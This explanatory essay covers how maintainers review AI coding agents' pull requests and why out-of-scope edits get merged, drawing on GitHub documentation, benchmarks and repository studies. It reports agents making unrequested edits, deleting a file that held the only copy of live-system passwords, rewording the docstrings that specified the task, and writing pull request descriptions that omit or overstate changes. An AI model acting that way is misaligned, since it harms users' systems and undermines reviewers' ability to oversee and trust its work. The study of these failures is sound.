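# Human review of AI-written code changes: why unrelated edits are flagged and merged anyway

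## How a pull request is reviewed and what makes an edit out of scope

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code. The code is kept in a repository, which stores every past version, and one line of versions, the main branch, is the official one. A contributor makes changes on a separate branch and then asks to have them added to the project. Other people read the diff, a line-by-line display of what the proposal adds and removes, and discuss it. They then either reject the proposal or merge it, which makes it part of the project. GitHub, which hosts the code of many projects, launched its version of the pull request in 2008.

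Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, list five current functions of a pull request. It groups changes that a project tests and merges together, gives reviewers a place to inspect and discuss them, records why the project accepted or rejected them, records who proposed and who approved them, and lets people without write access (permission to change the repository directly) propose changes.

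Coding agents, AI systems that plan and edit code by themselves, now open more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to a GitHub count from June 2026 cited by Treude and Baltes. Some of these contain edits that nobody requested. A reviewer may point out such an edit, and a maintainer, who decides what the project merges, may still merge it. GitHub's rules on who can comment, block and merge allow this. No study so far appears to have counted how often maintainers merge a pull request unchanged after such a warning.

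### From the task to the merge

In an invented example, users of a web application complain that the login page times out too soon, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens a pull request that changes 161 lines. Forty of them fix the timeout, and another 120 only reformat the indentation, line breaks and quotation marks in neighbouring code. The remaining line changes an unrelated default setting, so that the application will delete its log files after 7 days instead of 30.

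GitHub's own agent, Copilot, opens the pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review, as described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, automated workflows, which may include tests, do not run on the agent's changes by default until someone has looked at the pull request and clicked a button to allow them.

Anyone who can read a repository can review and comment on its pull requests, according to GitHub's documentation on reviews, so a public project is open to review by anyone. Many projects also have an automated reviewer, a program that posts review comments. Copilot also serves as GitHub's automated reviewer, and it examines every pull request in projects that have turned on automatic review. Since August 2026 this has included a full review of pull requests that Copilot's coding agent opened, and GitHub (2026) has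 lifted the earlier limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. So in the example, Copilot may well comment on changes made by its own coding agent.

However, since August 2025 the agent has responded to comments only when someone with write access mentions it by name. GitHub introduced this rule so that people could leave notes without the agent treating them as commands. Someone without write access who spots the log-file change can describe it in a comment, but depends on somebody else to act. A person also seems to be needed to act on an automated reviewer's comments, either by clicking a button on Copilot's comment to draft an instruction for the agent or by editing the branch by hand.

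In the last step, a person with write access presses the merge button or adds the pull request to the merge queue. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says this person is accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. GitHub's current documentation treats required approvals as a rule that administrators may turn on, which does not support the essay's claim that the merge button never became available without at least one approval from another developer. When administrators turn the rule on, GitHub does not count an approval from the developer who set the agent to work, so a second person must approve.

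### Which comments can block a merge

A reviewer on GitHub submits a review with one of three decisions. "Comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "Approve" signals that the changes are ready, and "Request changes" marks feedback that the author should address before merging. How each decision affects merging depends on the rules that administrators have set for the branch.

A required approval is one of those rules. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a given number of approving reviews before a merge, from people with write access or from a code owner, a person or team the project has made responsible for particular files. Approvals from anyone else don't count. Unless the project has chosen to cancel approvals when the diff changes, an approval still stands after the agent pushes another commit, so the log-file line could be added then and merged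 without any reviewer having seen it.

GitHub's pages differ on who can block a merge by requesting changes. *About protected branches* gives that power to a person with admin permissions, who must then approve before the merge can go ahead. *Available rules for rulesets*, which covers a newer way of setting the same rules, has nearly the same sentence but refers only to "someone". A discontinued version of the documentation limited the block to projects with required reviews and to reviewers with at least write access. That version is probably the closest to how the block works, since both current pages also place it under required reviews. If the reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the review. Under branch protection, people with admin permissions are also exempt from the rules by default.

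A plain comment does not stop the maintainer from merging unless the project requires comments to be answered. A team can also configure a pull request to merge automatically once it meets every requirement, so without that rule it can merge with comments unanswered and nobody present.

By default, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which neither approves a pull request nor requests changes, according to GitHub's guide to Copilot code review. An earlier version of the guide added that its reviews "will not block merging changes". The newer guide omits that sentence, apparently because administrators have been able, since September 2026, to let Copilot give approvals that count towards the required number. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) presents this feature as a public preview, and it is off by default. The guide offers no setting that lets Copilot request changes,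 so Copilot can help a pull request through more easily than it can hold one up.

An automated reviewer's comment cannot block a merge by itself, but a project can set up a block, usually with required status checks. These are automated tests or scans that must not fail before anyone can merge, and GitHub lets any integration with write access report a check's result. A team could have its automated reviewer report a failed check whenever it finds an edit outside the task and make that check required, so that the project's rule blocks the merge and the comment explains why.

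### What puts an edit out of scope

An edit is out of scope if the task did not ask for it and the requested change works without it. In the example, nobody asked the agent to add an import statement (which makes code from another file available), a small helper function that calculates the new timeout, or a definition of the type of value that function returns. These edits are still in scope and count among the 40 needed lines, because the fix would not run without them.

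A workable test of whether an edit is in scope is whether the requested change would still work without it. The login fix breaks without the import, but it would still keep users logged in, as the developer wanted, without the 120 reformatted lines or the new log-file default.

Some edits are hard to classify with this test. Suppose the agent renames a function while fixing the timeout, then updates the thirty places that call it. The new name makes those updates necessary, but the fix did not need a new name, so the rename and the updates are all out of scope. The login page works without new tests for the timeout, but most projects expect tests with any fix and would count them as part of the task. All 120 reformatted lines may come from a formatting tool that the project runs on every file an author changes, with no decision by the agent. In such cases, the boundary depends on the project's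 customs as well as the wording of the task, and competent reviewers can disagree about it. Controlled tests can measure how often agents make unrequested edits, but any rate will depend partly on how the testers classify these cases.

Judging whether an edit is out of scope is an ordinary part of review. Zhang and Sun (2026), who argue for a different kind of pull request in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, observe that reviewers check not only syntax but also whether a request belongs in the project, whether it conflicts with past design decisions, and how much work it will take to maintain. The diff alone is a poor guide to these questions because it shows what changed but usually not why. A reviewer who sees the log-file line cannot tell from the diff whether the agent changed it by accident or the developer asked for the change partway through.

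### Why unrelated edits matter

The most obvious problem with unrelated edits is that they give reviewers more to read. A reviewer who wanted to check 40 lines now has to read 161, and reviewers' time is already short. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on the future of pull requests, and the most common problem, raised in 35 of them, was that reviewers can't keep up. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, so the count may not represent the industry, but this was also the only problem that appeared in every type of source, including maintainers' policies.

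Unrelated edits can also hide a change in what the program does. The 120 reformatted lines don't affect the application's behaviour, and a reviewer who has confirmed this for the first fifty may assume it's true of the rest. The changed log-file default is mixed in with them and looks similar. The login page's tests won't catch it, because they pass whether logs are kept for 30 days or 7.

There is some experimental evidence that small differences in behaviour can pass the tests and cause trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave an agent a follow-on task, once on top of the agent-written code and once on top of the human original. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the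 agent solved fewer follow-on tasks when it built on agent code, with the largest fall being from 45.2% to 32.0%. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the gap, and the clearest predictors were subtle differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. The agents were asked to write this code, so the experiment is indirect evidence about unrequested edits. The concern may be greater for those edits, since a reviewer at least expects requested code to behave in a new way.

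Unrelated edits also make a pull request harder to undo. A revert is a later change that reverses a merged one, and it normally takes back everything that was merged together. Suppose that a month after the merge, the team investigates a security incident and finds that the logs it needs are gone. Reverting the pull request would restore the old default but also bring back the login bug. If other developers have since edited any of the reformatted lines, the revert will also conflict with their work, and someone will have to resolve the conflicts by hand. Separate commits (saved steps within the pull request) would help, but many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge, and agents may not separate their work to begin with. Treude and Baltes recall an older criticism of Git, the version-control system on which GitHub runs, that its commits serve both to save work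 and to group related changes. An agent that saves all its edits at once, related or not, produces a tangled change, which is one that mixes several purposes.

An out-of-scope edit can still be a good one. The reformatting might be overdue, and there may be good reasons to keep logs for only a week. The objection is that these edits are bundled with an unrelated change. Moving them to a separate pull request would require a second review and a second wait, and a maintainer with forty proposals in the queue may reasonably decide that this isn't worth it.

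### How a warning can end in a merge

Suppose a reviewer leaves a scope warning, a comment saying that the log-file line and the reformatting do not belong in a login fix, and the maintainer merges all 161 lines anyway. At least five different sequences of events could explain the merge.

- Nobody read the warning. The approving reviewer looked at the login code, saw that it was right, and went no further. Copilot's interface can contribute to this: since November 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), later reviews of the same pull request collapse and then hide findings unrelated to the most recent changes. A warning about the log files could drop out of view after the developer asks for one more correction to the timeout.

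- Someone read it and judged it wrong. Perhaps the developer had agreed the new default with a colleague and forgot to write it in the task. Automated reviewers are often enough mistaken for this to be a sensible response. In GitHub's own trials, which Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) summarises, the most accurate of three Copilot review settings produced comments that pointed to real issues 75% of the time. The figure covers comments of every kind, and its accuracy on scope in particular may be better or worse.

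- The maintainer agreed with the warning and accepted the edit as harmless. For the reformatting this is easy to defend. For the log-file default it is a judgement about risk, and it may be a bad one.

- The maintainer agreed and put the repair off. Users cannot log in properly today, so the fix goes out now, and a note to restore the old default joins the list of things to do.

- Someone closed the thread without a repair. GitHub lets people mark a review conversation as resolved, and the mark does not depend on any change to the code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require All Conversations To Be Resolved Before Merge*, a policy from an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends making resolution compulsory because people may otherwise forget comments or deliberately ignore them. Compulsory resolution does make someone click on the thread, but it cannot make them fix the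 line.

The merged code is identical in all five cases. The cases differ in what people knew and decided, and the pull request may record little of that. In August 2026, GitHub began letting people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". "Incorrect" fits a warning that someone judged wrong. "Won't fix" could mean that someone accepted the edit as harmless or that the maintainer postponed a repair. Someone rushing to clear threads may choose "Addressed" when nothing has changed, and a warning that nobody reads gets no label.

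Oversight has plainly failed when no one reads the warning, or when someone closes the thread just to get rid of it. It has worked when a reviewer considers the warning and correctly rejects it, although a simple count of ignored warnings would include that case. Accepting an edit as harmless is also oversight, but how good it is depends on whether the person looked at what the edit does. A maintainer who approves the 120 reformatted lines at a glance has lost little, but one who approves the log-file default just as quickly has missed the only line that changes how the application behaves outside the login page. When a repair is postponed, no one can tell at the time of the merge whether oversight worked, because that depends on whether anyone comes back to make the repair.

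## Controlled tests of coding agents: how often they edit what nobody asked for

In a controlled test, researchers decide in advance what changes a task allows, give the task to an agent and compare the result with those limits. They don't have to guess afterwards whether a developer had agreed to a change. Published rates of unrequested edits still range from under 1% of runs to more than half, largely because the tests count different things. Some count reworded descriptions in the code, while others count deleted files or restructured functions. Not all of these would appear in a diff for a reviewer to flag.

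### Text and files outside the task

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,400 small tasks built from 115 GitHub projects. In the first group, the researchers removed the body of a function, kept its docstring (a description of what the function should do, stored with the code) and had an agent write the body again. In other tasks, the agent had to delete a file, move a function to a different file and update the code that refers to it, or run or test a function without disturbing the project.

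A program then compared the project before and after each run. It flagged the run if the agent had changed the docstring, the surrounding code or another file, or had left behind a file nobody requested. An AI model judged what this comparison could not show, such as whether the agent had completed the task. Its verdicts on completion matched the majority of three human judges in only 72% of 200 sampled runs, so the last column below is less reliable than the others. The figures are percentages of runs in the function-writing tasks.

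| Agent | Model | Docstring altered | Surrounding code changed | Unrequested file left behind | Unrelated file modified | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 18.0 |
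| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 45.2 |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.7 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 24.3 |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 31.0 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 70.8 |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest numbers are for docstrings. In their abstract, Do and colleagues describe the 50.5% as "unintended modification of user inputs", which sounds more serious than a changed description. Rewording a docstring doesn't normally affect how a program runs, but it can mislead a reviewer because the docstring was the specification for the task. A reviewer who checks the new function against a reworded docstring is partly checking the agent's work against the agent's own wording.

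Changes to surrounding code, which are closer to the log-file line in the login example, occurred in 0.2% to 21.5% of runs. The program compared this code, including imports, with the original file, so it may have counted some new imports that the agent's version needed, which would be in scope. Agents seldom modified unrelated files in these tasks, with a rate of 1% or less in nine of the ten pairings.

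The same model behaved differently from one agent to another. GPT-5 altered docstrings in 31.0% of runs with Agno and 59.3% with OpenHands. Some low rates may reflect failed work, since Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash altered few docstrings but also failed to complete two-thirds of its tasks. Claude Code, however, finished nearly all its tasks and left most of the existing text alone. Do and colleagues ran it with only one model, so either the agent or the model could explain the result.

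When the task was to run or test a function, unrequested files became common. Claude Code left them in 79.0% of runs and OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder in 78.0%, compared with 2.5% for Agno with GPT-5. Many were test scripts and drafts. The testing instructions allowed a separate test set-up where one was needed, so reviewers might not object to all of these files. Stray files are at least easy to see in a diff, and a maintainer can have them deleted without affecting the rest of the change.

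Do and colleagues also tried to reduce the rates, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents and OpenHands. Written rules in the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, made little difference. The average rate across all eleven kinds of misbehaviour in the benchmark rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Their other method, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to pick a few rules and limited-purpose editing tools for each task, including a tool that can change only one function's body. With CODE-KIT, the rate of altered docstrings and function bodies fell from 11.9% to 0.3% in smolagents. It fell only from 16.9% to 10.7% in OpenHands, where the agent could still bypass the limited-purpose tools with its general file editor and shell commands.

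### Actions that may never reach a diff

Prompt wording had a larger effect in a benchmark of unauthorised actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in which they could do more than they were authorised to do. In one, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

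The benchmark defines an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the machine or reads from a location marked as sensitive. Each scenario contains traps for such actions. A program examines the commands, the agent's own record of its tool use, and copies of the files from before and after the run, and marks the run as overeager if at least one trap was triggered.

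These are actions on a machine, and many would not appear in a pull request. Teams normally keep password files out of the repository, so a reviewer reading the diff after the tidying job would see nothing missing. The overeager rate therefore cannot be used as the rate of out-of-scope edits. The benchmark is useful here mainly because it tests how agents behave when a user states the limits of a job.

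Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. Removing the block raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 scenarios) when it ran the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Listing the limits of every task may well be good practice for developers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the prompt, the number of distracting files and other features, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results also differed between versions of the small paired set generated from different random seeds. Without the consent block, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 21.1% of scenarios in one version and 6.6% in another.

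In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, the choice of agent mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Stopping to ask did not seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks across the models and Claude Code completed 69.9%.

Even 27.7% is not an estimate for everyday work, because Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted overeager one, so every scenario offers a chance to go wrong. When people checked a sample of 50 runs, they also found that about a quarter of those the scoring program had flagged were acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario.

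### Do agents stray more than people?

Neither benchmark had human developers do the same work. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with human developers on one kind of edit, tangled refactoring. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming a variable or splitting a long function in two. It is tangled when it is mixed with a bug fix or a new feature.

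Tian and colleagues used 128 reported issues from Java projects, each with the patch (set of code changes) that human developers had written to resolve it. They checked that none of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring. Three agent frameworks, each running 12 different models, had already attempted all 128 issues, producing 3,691 patches that could be analysed. The researchers ran RefactoringMiner, a program that recognises more than 100 types of refactoring, on both the human and agent patches.

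| Who wrote the patches | Patches | With at least one tangled refactoring | Tangled refactorings per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 1,435 | 25.85% | 1.19 |
| Agentless | 1,207 | 22.04% | 0.38 |
| OpenHands | 1,049 | 14.68% | 0.26 |
| All agents | 3,691 | 21.43% | 0.66 |
| Human developers | 128 | 36.72% | 1.75 |

Human developers mixed refactoring into their fixes more often than any of the three frameworks or 12 models did. The models' rates ranged from 11.46% to 28.78%. For 25.52% of the agent patches, the developer had refactored while resolving the same issue and the agent had not. For 10.65%, only the agent had refactored.

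Tian and colleagues suggest that frameworks giving a model more freedom produce more refactoring. This fits SWE-agent, but OpenHands also gives its models a good deal of freedom and had the lowest refactoring rate. How restrained an agent appears seems to depend heavily on what a test measures. OpenHands was also the most cautious agent in the overeager benchmark, but with GPT-5 it altered more docstrings than any other agent-model pairing in the tests by Do and colleagues.

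The comparison has some weaknesses. The human patches were the benchmark's reference solutions, while the agent patches included many that did not work, and a failed attempt may contain less refactoring only because it contains fewer changes overall. More importantly, a tangled refactoring is not necessarily out of scope, because some fixes require restructuring the surrounding code first. Tian and colleagues had two AI models classify each refactoring in the agent patches as necessary or unnecessary. One labelled 46% of them unnecessary and the other 58%. Nobody checked these labels against a large set of human judgements, and the models did not classify the refactorings in the human patches. The study therefore shows that people refactor more during a fix, but not whether they do more unnecessary refactoring.

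*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It compares agents and developers by the share of changed code that the task needed, and appears to use tests to determine which code was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of issues from Python projects, an average of 11.3% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% in the developers' patches for the same issues. Of 18 models, 11 left less unneeded code than the developers. On a second set of tasks, DeepSWE, agents and developers had about the same share of unneeded code.

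If tests decide which changes were needed, the log-file default would correctly count as unneeded. But a useful change that no test covers would also count as unneeded, whether a person or an agent made it.

The same study helps explain why agents have a reputation for excess. The agents' patches had 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files, so most of the extra lines were tests. A reviewer still has to read those tests and may reasonably feel that the agent did too much, even in a project that expects tests with every fix.

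The two comparisons are evidence against the belief that agents stray from the task more often than people do. People also stray more than many reviewers might assume. Earlier research by Herbold and colleagues, cited by Tian and colleagues, found that only about half of the code changed in bug-fixing commits directly contributed to the fix.

The percentage of patches in which an agent strays doesn't measure how far it strays. Before calculating their rates, Tian and colleagues excluded two patches by OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both, the agent had rolled an entire project back to an older version, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner had wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings. Excluding them made sense for a count of refactorings, but they were plainly edits that nobody wants in a bug fix.

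Tian and colleagues found an equally extreme case in a real pull request. The issue asked for the removal of three lines of unused code, and the agent produced 16,881 changed lines across 89 files. In a second case, from the celestia-core project, the task was to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test. The agent added much more, and a developer replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum." The developers required the extra code to be removed before the patch could go ahead, so the scope warning did hold up this change. These two cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often that happens.

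### What unrequested edits do to a patch

Tian and colleagues found that agent patches with a tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than those without one, after controlling for issue difficulty, agent, model and patch size. They found no significant link between tangled refactorings and whether a patch resolved the issue.

One agent had to add a second version of a function alongside the original, but it changed the original's inputs instead. The code then failed to compile because another part of the project still required the old form. A project that runs automated tests would probably catch this kind of damage during review.

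Tian and colleagues then tested RefUntangle, a tool designed to clean up an agent's finished patch. An AI model classifies each refactoring by whether it is necessary and safe. The tool keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and marks unnecessary ones for removal. The model then rewrites the patch to make these changes.

The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.75% to 29.62% with DeepSeek-V3.2 doing this work, and from 18.92% to 47.03% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6 of 476 previously failing patches now resolved their issue with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 16 of 370 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

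These gains don't show whether such a tool would help a reviewer. Tian and colleagues left out every patch that already resolved its issue, and those are the patches a maintainer is most likely to consider merging. The experiment therefore did not test whether a tool can remove unrelated edits without breaking a working fix. The results also compare the repaired patches only with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from giving a model a second attempt.

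In Patel and colleagues' experiment on rewritten functions, an AI model compared each of 2,517 agent versions with the human original and picked one of ten labels for the main difference. The label "extra edits" applied if the requested functions behaved compatibly with the originals but the agent had also changed other functions or files unnecessarily. Imports and helper functions that the requested code used did not count, as with out-of-scope edits generally.

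The paper doesn't report how often the label applied. Any count would have been too low, because six other labels took priority. If an agent changed how a requested function handled errors and also edited an unrelated file, the main label described the error handling.

A reviewer looking only for changes in unrelated files would miss some unrequested behaviour. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, the agent's version of a menu option included a "disabled" setting that the human version lacked, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The setting was in code that the agent had good reason to edit. The agent repeated the setting when it added another option in the follow-on task, and all nine tests for that task failed.

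### When review produces the unrelated edit

Asking an agent to review code can lead it to make changes that the original task did not need. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, researchers asked agents to review and fix pull requests that were already correct, and the agents edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs. The test used only five pull requests, so these percentages may not hold more widely, but the tendency makes sense because an instruction to review and fix code suggests that something needs fixing.

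A reviewer's comment can lead to a change without requesting one. *Adversarial Review* describes a case in which a reviewer's speculative question turned a 24-line patch into a 32-line patch that failed. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a careful reviewer can make a pull request worse.

In the login example, an automated reviewer might ask whether the timeout could ever be negative. Someone passes the comment to the coding agent, which adds a check, an error message and a new setting for the minimum value. These additions are out of scope because the login fix worked without them. But if a second reviewer objects, the maintainer will see the earlier comment and may merge the additions because somebody apparently wanted them.

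Unrequested edits are hard to measure from the finished diff alone. If the merged code includes a new setting that the original task didn't mention, a researcher who compares the code with the task will count the setting against the agent, while one who reads the whole review discussion may decide that the reviewer asked for it. Both readings are defensible, so a study needs to state which it uses.

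### From benchmark rates to real projects

The benchmarks end when the agent finishes, so none of their rates includes a maintainer's decision. If 11% of an agent's code is unneeded, a reviewer might notice all of it or none. The developer who ran the agent might also delete the unneeded code before opening the pull request.

Benchmark tasks also have fixed wording and scoring rules, so they cannot reflect requests that change during the work or conventions that differ between projects.

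These rates may also be too high or too low for the newer models developers now have. The models in Tian and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and those Do and colleagues tested date from 2025. Because the same model can behave so differently in two agents, a team that wants a rate for its own work would have to measure the combination of model and agent it uses.

A scoring program checks a patch against the original task and a list of what the agent was allowed to change. A human reviewer usually starts instead from the pull request's title and description, which the agent may have written and which may omit the unrelated edit.

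## Repository records: what agent pull requests contain and what is merged

Much of the research on coding agents in real projects draws on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. This subset also includes comments, reviews, commits and related issues.

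A pull request counts as an agent's work if the agent left a mark on it. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the mark can be a bot account, a label or a note in the commit data. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, extended the data similarly by searching for branch names starting with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", for Devin's bot account and for a line naming Claude as co-author. A developer who copies an agent's code into their own branch may leave none of these marks. AIDev then omits the pull request or, worse, includes it among the human ones.

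*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the agents' pull requests in the smaller set from December 2024 to July 2025, and the human ones that researchers compare them with from January to June 2025. At the rate GitHub counted in June 2026, agents open more pull requests in two days than AIDev contains, so the dataset describes an early stage of agent use. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of the pull requests in the smaller set, so an average for "agents" is largely an average for Codex.

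The biggest gap in the records for studying scope is that they often don't show what the developer asked for. A linked issue may state the task, but the instructions a developer types to an agent usually aren't saved in the repository. Researchers therefore can't check every edit against the request, as they can in a benchmark. Instead, they have measured features that may accompany out-of-scope edits, such as a large diff, a mixture of purposes or an incomplete description.

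### Size and the chance of a merge

Maintainers merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests studied in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The rate varied widely by agent and task.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, all tasks | Merged, documentation | Merged, bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 68% |
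| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 42% |

These rates can't rank the agents by quality, because the agents worked in different projects with different review habits.

Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, but only slightly. In a randomly chosen pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would change more lines about 58% of the time and more files about 55% of the time. Failed automated checks distinguished the two groups somewhat better.

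Ehsani and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of size. They report that each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their coefficient implies a reduction of only about 0.3% per thousand lines. By that estimate, the 121 unneeded lines in the login example would barely change its chance of being merged. The true effect could be larger, because the regression weights every line equally and a few enormous pull requests may have pulled the estimate toward zero.

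### Do agents make larger changes than people?

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The Claude Code group added a median of 48 lines and the human group 24, although both changed a median of two files. Watanabe and colleagues classified a sample of merged pull requests by hand and found more than one purpose in 39.9% of those made with Claude Code and 12.2% of the human ones.

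The most common combinations of changes paired a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring with tests. Most projects want tests, so many reviewers would not object to that mixture. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* similarly found that tests made up most of the extra lines in agents' patches.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests from AIDev with 5,081 merged human ones, and the human ones tended to change more lines and files. The difference was small for added lines and moderate for files. They also report that human pull requests often had more commits, but their totals average 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A few agent pull requests with very long histories could explain this mismatch, though they do not discuss it.

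A third comparison, in *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any difference. In popular Python projects, agents added an average of 23.8 lines per changed file and people added 23.0.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. Watanabe and colleagues held the developer and the project constant and included rejected pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, three-quarters of them from Codex, and did not match them by developer. The matched comparison is better evidence of what happens when a developer starts using an agent, but it covers only one agent, in its first two months. None of the three studies shows how many added lines were unrequested.

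### When the description and the code don't match

A reviewer who hasn't seen the task can still compare the diff with the pull request's description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored how well the two matched, from 0 to 1, in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026). File types account for 40% of the score. For example, if the description mentions tests, the diff should change test files. Another 30% depends on whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed, and the last 30% on whether its wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

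Researchers found serious mismatches in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 0.4% for Devin and 8.7% for Copilot. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, they found that about a quarter of those flagged by the mismatch score were not serious mismatches, and that the score had missed 45% of the serious mismatches.

The score would probably also miss the log-file line in the login example. Changing one default barely affects the size of the diff, and it may not add a new file type or make the pull request look less like a bug fix. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents make edits without mentioning them.

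Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% were "scope understated", meaning the description left out significant changes. This type made up 40.5% of mismatched refactoring pull requests. An omitted change may still be in scope, since the developer may have asked for it and the agent may have written a poor summary.

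A full description can cause a different problem by making an unrelated edit look intended. If the description in the login example says only "Fix login timeout", a reviewer who compares it with the diff has a reason to question the log-file line. A reviewer who trusts the description loses that reason if it says "Fix login timeout and shorten log retention", because it then matches the code. Only the original task, or the developer who set it, can show that nobody asked for the change.

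Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' pull request descriptions matched their diffs slightly better than people's did. However, the study's measures of similarity in meaning gave high scores to nearly all pull requests, so one changed line that the description left out would hardly lower the score.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of those. Excluding Copilot, the paper's figures give merge rates of roughly 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished drafts.

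Merged pull requests with mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest. The 55.8-hour average covers only 115 pull requests. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of them and averages about 34 hours, so the three it leaves out seem to have been very slow and to account for much of the delay. Mismatched pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, so the longer wait is not a sign of closer reading.

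### What a rejection or a merge reveals

There is little evidence in the reasons for rejection that maintainers often reject pull requests because of unrelated edits. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that 228 had received no meaningful attention from a person, another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks. The category closest to scope, "unwanted feature", had 24 cases and includes both features that a project did not want and changes that maintainers considered excessive or unnecessary. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs."

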